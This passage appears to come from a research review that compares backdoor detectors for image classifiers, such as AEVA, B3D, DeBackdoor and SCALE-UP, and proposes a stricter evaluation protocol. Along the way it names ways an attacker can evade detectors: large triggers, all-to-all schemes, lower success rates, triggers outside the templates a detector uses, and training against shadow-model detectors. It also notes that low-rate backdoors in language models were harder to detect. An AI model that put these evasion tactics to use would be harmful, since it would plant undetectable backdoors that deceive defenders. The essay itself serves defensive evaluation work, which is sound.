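There is least evidence on how detectors perform against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker can evade AEVA and B3D with little adaptation, by using a large trigger, several infected classes or an all-to-all scheme. DeBackdoor can detect some of these attacks, but the eight attacks in its evaluation all come from earlier papers, so none was designed to evade it.

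An attacker could try to evade DeBackdoor by using a trigger that no template covers, or by accepting a lower attack success rate (ASR). DeBackdoor relies on the assumption that attackers want an ASR above 95%, but an intruder at a door with face recognition can usually try again. If a trigger works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. DeBackdoor would still catch such a model if its search found another trigger that works on more than 95% of images. In language models, backdoors trained with few poisoned examples and only to an ASR of 70% were harder to detect than more intensively trained ones, so DeBackdoor should also be tested on backdoors with a lower ASR.

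Some published attacks are designed to resist trigger inversion. Detectors that learn from shadow models have had more adversarial testing, and both MNTD and ArcGen lost accuracy when the attacker trained against them.

### Evaluations by other researchers

Most evidence on how a detector performs outside its original paper comes from researchers presenting a rival detector, as with the tests of AEVA and B3D on WaNet. These tests are useful because the detector's developers didn't choose the conditions, but the researchers running them have little reason to spend time getting the best results from an older method.

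Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared existing defences without proposing a new one, although four members of the team had helped to develop BAN, one of the detectors in their tests. The team reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, and found that the usual tests cover a narrow range:

- About 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet.
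- Most papers used between one and five attacks, and BadNets and blended triggers were the most common choices.
- None of the five most frequently tested attacks dates from after 2021.
- About 58% of the defences considered an attacker who knows the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at conferences on AI.

According to the paper's conclusion, 73% of defences used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that most papers used three datasets, so the weaker statement in its introduction is safer.

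Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet). Most of the defences repair a model or control its training. The 16 include Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP, but not B3D, AEVA or DeBackdoor.

In a test of model-level detection on ten poisoned models, Neural Cleanse and two later white-box methods, Unicorn and BAN, detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks. AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. The methods missed successful Narcissus attacks, which poison only images that already belong to the target class. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18, the type of network that papers use most, than on other architectures. The experiment was small, and it included no clean models, so it gives no false alarm rate.

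SCALE-UP, the input-level test that brightens images, did much worse than in its original paper. The table shows the average ASR that remained on CIFAR-100 after two defences had run. It includes BadExpert as a rough baseline for the attacks without any defence, because Abad and colleagues found that BadExpert did not reduce the ASR.

| Training images poisoned | ASR with SCALE-UP | ASR with BadExpert |
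|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 66.8% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 73.9% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 98.7% |

If BadExpert had no effect, SCALE-UP stopped only 11% to 27% of the triggered images that would otherwise have worked. The original SCALE-UP paper reported AUROCs above 0.9 for most attacks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since a test can rank images well and still stop few of them if the threshold is too strict. The mix of attacks also matters, because it includes AdvDoor, which is similar to the attack that gave the weakest result in SCALE-UP's own paper.

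Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and acknowledge that this probably made several of them look worse than they could be. The results are still a fair guide to what a defender would get, because a defender who doesn't know the attack has nothing to tune the settings on. Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times, with only random variation between runs. The remaining ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run per setting, which is common in this field, can be misleading.

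### Why published accuracies can't be compared directly

On CIFAR-10, B3D's accuracy is 97.5% and AEVA's is about 93.5%, averaged over its infected and benign models. This ranking depends on how the two papers calculate accuracy, though it seems plausible because B3D uses class probabilities and AEVA uses only labels.

Dong and colleagues count a backdoored model as detected even if B3D flags other classes besides the true target, whereas *AEVA* does not. Three quarters of the CIFAR-10 models in B3D's evaluation were backdoored, compared with half in AEVA's. The next table compares the detectors under AEVA's stricter rule, with equal weight for clean and backdoored models.

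| | B3D | AEVA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by each paper's own rule | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| Backdoored models with only the target flagged | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| Clean models passed | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Average of the two rows above | 91.3% | 93.5% |

The order is now reversed, with AEVA ahead, but the two papers used different networks and triggers, so their results don't show that AEVA is the better detector. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers may come entirely from differences in their counting rules.

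Results for other detectors are even harder to compare. DeBackdoor and MNTD mostly report AUROC, which leaves out the problem of choosing a threshold, while Abad and colleagues report the ASR that remains after a defence has run. Even figures within a single paper are not always comparable. In DeBackdoor's comparison with white-box methods, most figures for the other detectors come from the paper that introduced FreeEagle, so no single team ran all the detectors under the same conditions.

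### How many flagged models have a backdoor

Even a directly comparable accuracy would not tell a defender what to make of a flagged model, because that also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that a repository holds 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers and that 1 in 100 has a backdoor. With AEVA's detection rate of 91.7%, and a false alarm rate of 4.6% (it passed 95.4% of benign models), the results would be:

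| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 455 | 547 |
| Passed | 8 | 9,445 | 9,453 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 547 flagged models, 92 (about 17%) have a backdoor. AEVA's strict counting rule has little effect on this share, which would rise only to 18% even if AEVA flagged all 100 backdoored models.

The false alarm rate matters much more, and on CIFAR-10 it is estimated from only 11 errors in 240 benign models. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2.6% to 8%, so the share of flagged models that have a backdoor could be between 10% and 26%. On TinyImageNet, where AEVA wrongly flagged 2 of 240 benign models, the share would be just over half. If 1 model in 10 had a backdoor instead of 1 in 100, the share on CIFAR-10 would be about 69%.

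A flag therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering. A pass is more informative, since only 8 of the 9,453 models that pass have a backdoor. Passing lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to less than 0.1%.

All of this assumes that the attackers use the kinds of attack on which AEVA was tested. Suppose instead that all 100 backdoors are WaNet warps and that AEVA flags them no more often than clean models. It would then flag about 5 backdoored models and 455 clean ones. Of the flagged models, 1% would have a backdoor, the same share as among the models that passed. The defender would learn nothing about which models have backdoors, and could not tell from the results that AEVA had failed.

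### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would keep whole attack families from the detector's developers. The developers might work with patches and blended patterns, while the organisers test on warps, filters, learned noise and natural features, in all-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific versions. Before the test, the developers would have to finalise everything that can encode knowledge of an attack, such as DeBackdoor's templates and the shadow models of MNTD, BProm and ArcGen. Freezing the code and then testing it on attacks that appear later would be a simple way to enforce this.

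The developers should also fix the threshold beforehand, or the rule that computes it from the clean data a defender would have. Each detector then gives one verdict per model, and the organisers can report a detection rate and a false alarm rate alongside the AUROC. They should score flagging the right model separately from naming the right target label, so that readers don't have to guess which of these a paper counted as a detection.

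The clean models in a test should vary as much as the backdoored ones. In most published tests, one team trained all the clean models with the same recipe. A better collection would include different architectures and data augmentation, adversarial training, fine-tuned public models, and models with classes that are easy to reach even without a backdoor. It would also have to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1% takes at least 299 clean models with no false alarms. Showing with the same confidence that it detects more than 95% of an attack family takes at least 59 backdoored models with no misses.

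Ten families would then require 590 backdoored models and 299 clean ones per dataset, or 889 in total. This is feasible, since the AEVA experiments used 1,440 models over three datasets. Because real detectors make mistakes, the organisers would need several hundred more models to measure error rates precisely. They should also check on fresh images that each backdoor works, so that detectors aren't penalised for missing ones that don't. Abad and colleagues found, for example, that Narcissus and AdvDoor had a low ASR on MNIST.

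Every result should come with a query budget. The organisers could test each detector at 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million queries, with separate results for score access and label-only access. MNTD would fit within the smallest budget, while the estimated query counts for B3D and AEVA exceed the largest. The organisers should also report the time and data needed to train shadow models next to the query count, or detectors trained in advance would seem to need almost no time or data.

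Finally, a separate team of attackers should get the detector's code and threshold and try to evade it. The rules would have to limit the loss of clean accuracy and set a minimum attack success rate, preferably well below 95%. The detector's developers would not be allowed to change anything after seeing these attacks.

The main figure to report from a test across attack families is the detection rate for the worst family. If a detector catches every model in nine of ten equally sized families and none in the tenth, its average is 90%, but an attacker who knows this will use the tenth. Some backdoors cannot be detected through queries alone, so no query-only detector can score well against every possible attacker. The test's organisers would therefore also have to state which attackers they included.

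A much smaller but still useful experiment would be to run DeBackdoor on WaNet models with only the patch and blended templates, at the standard threshold of 95%. If it still detected most of them, the method would not depend on knowing the attack family. If its results fell to AEVA's level, its success on WaNet would be due to the warp template. Popovic and colleagues have published their code and example backdoored models, so other researchers could try this now.
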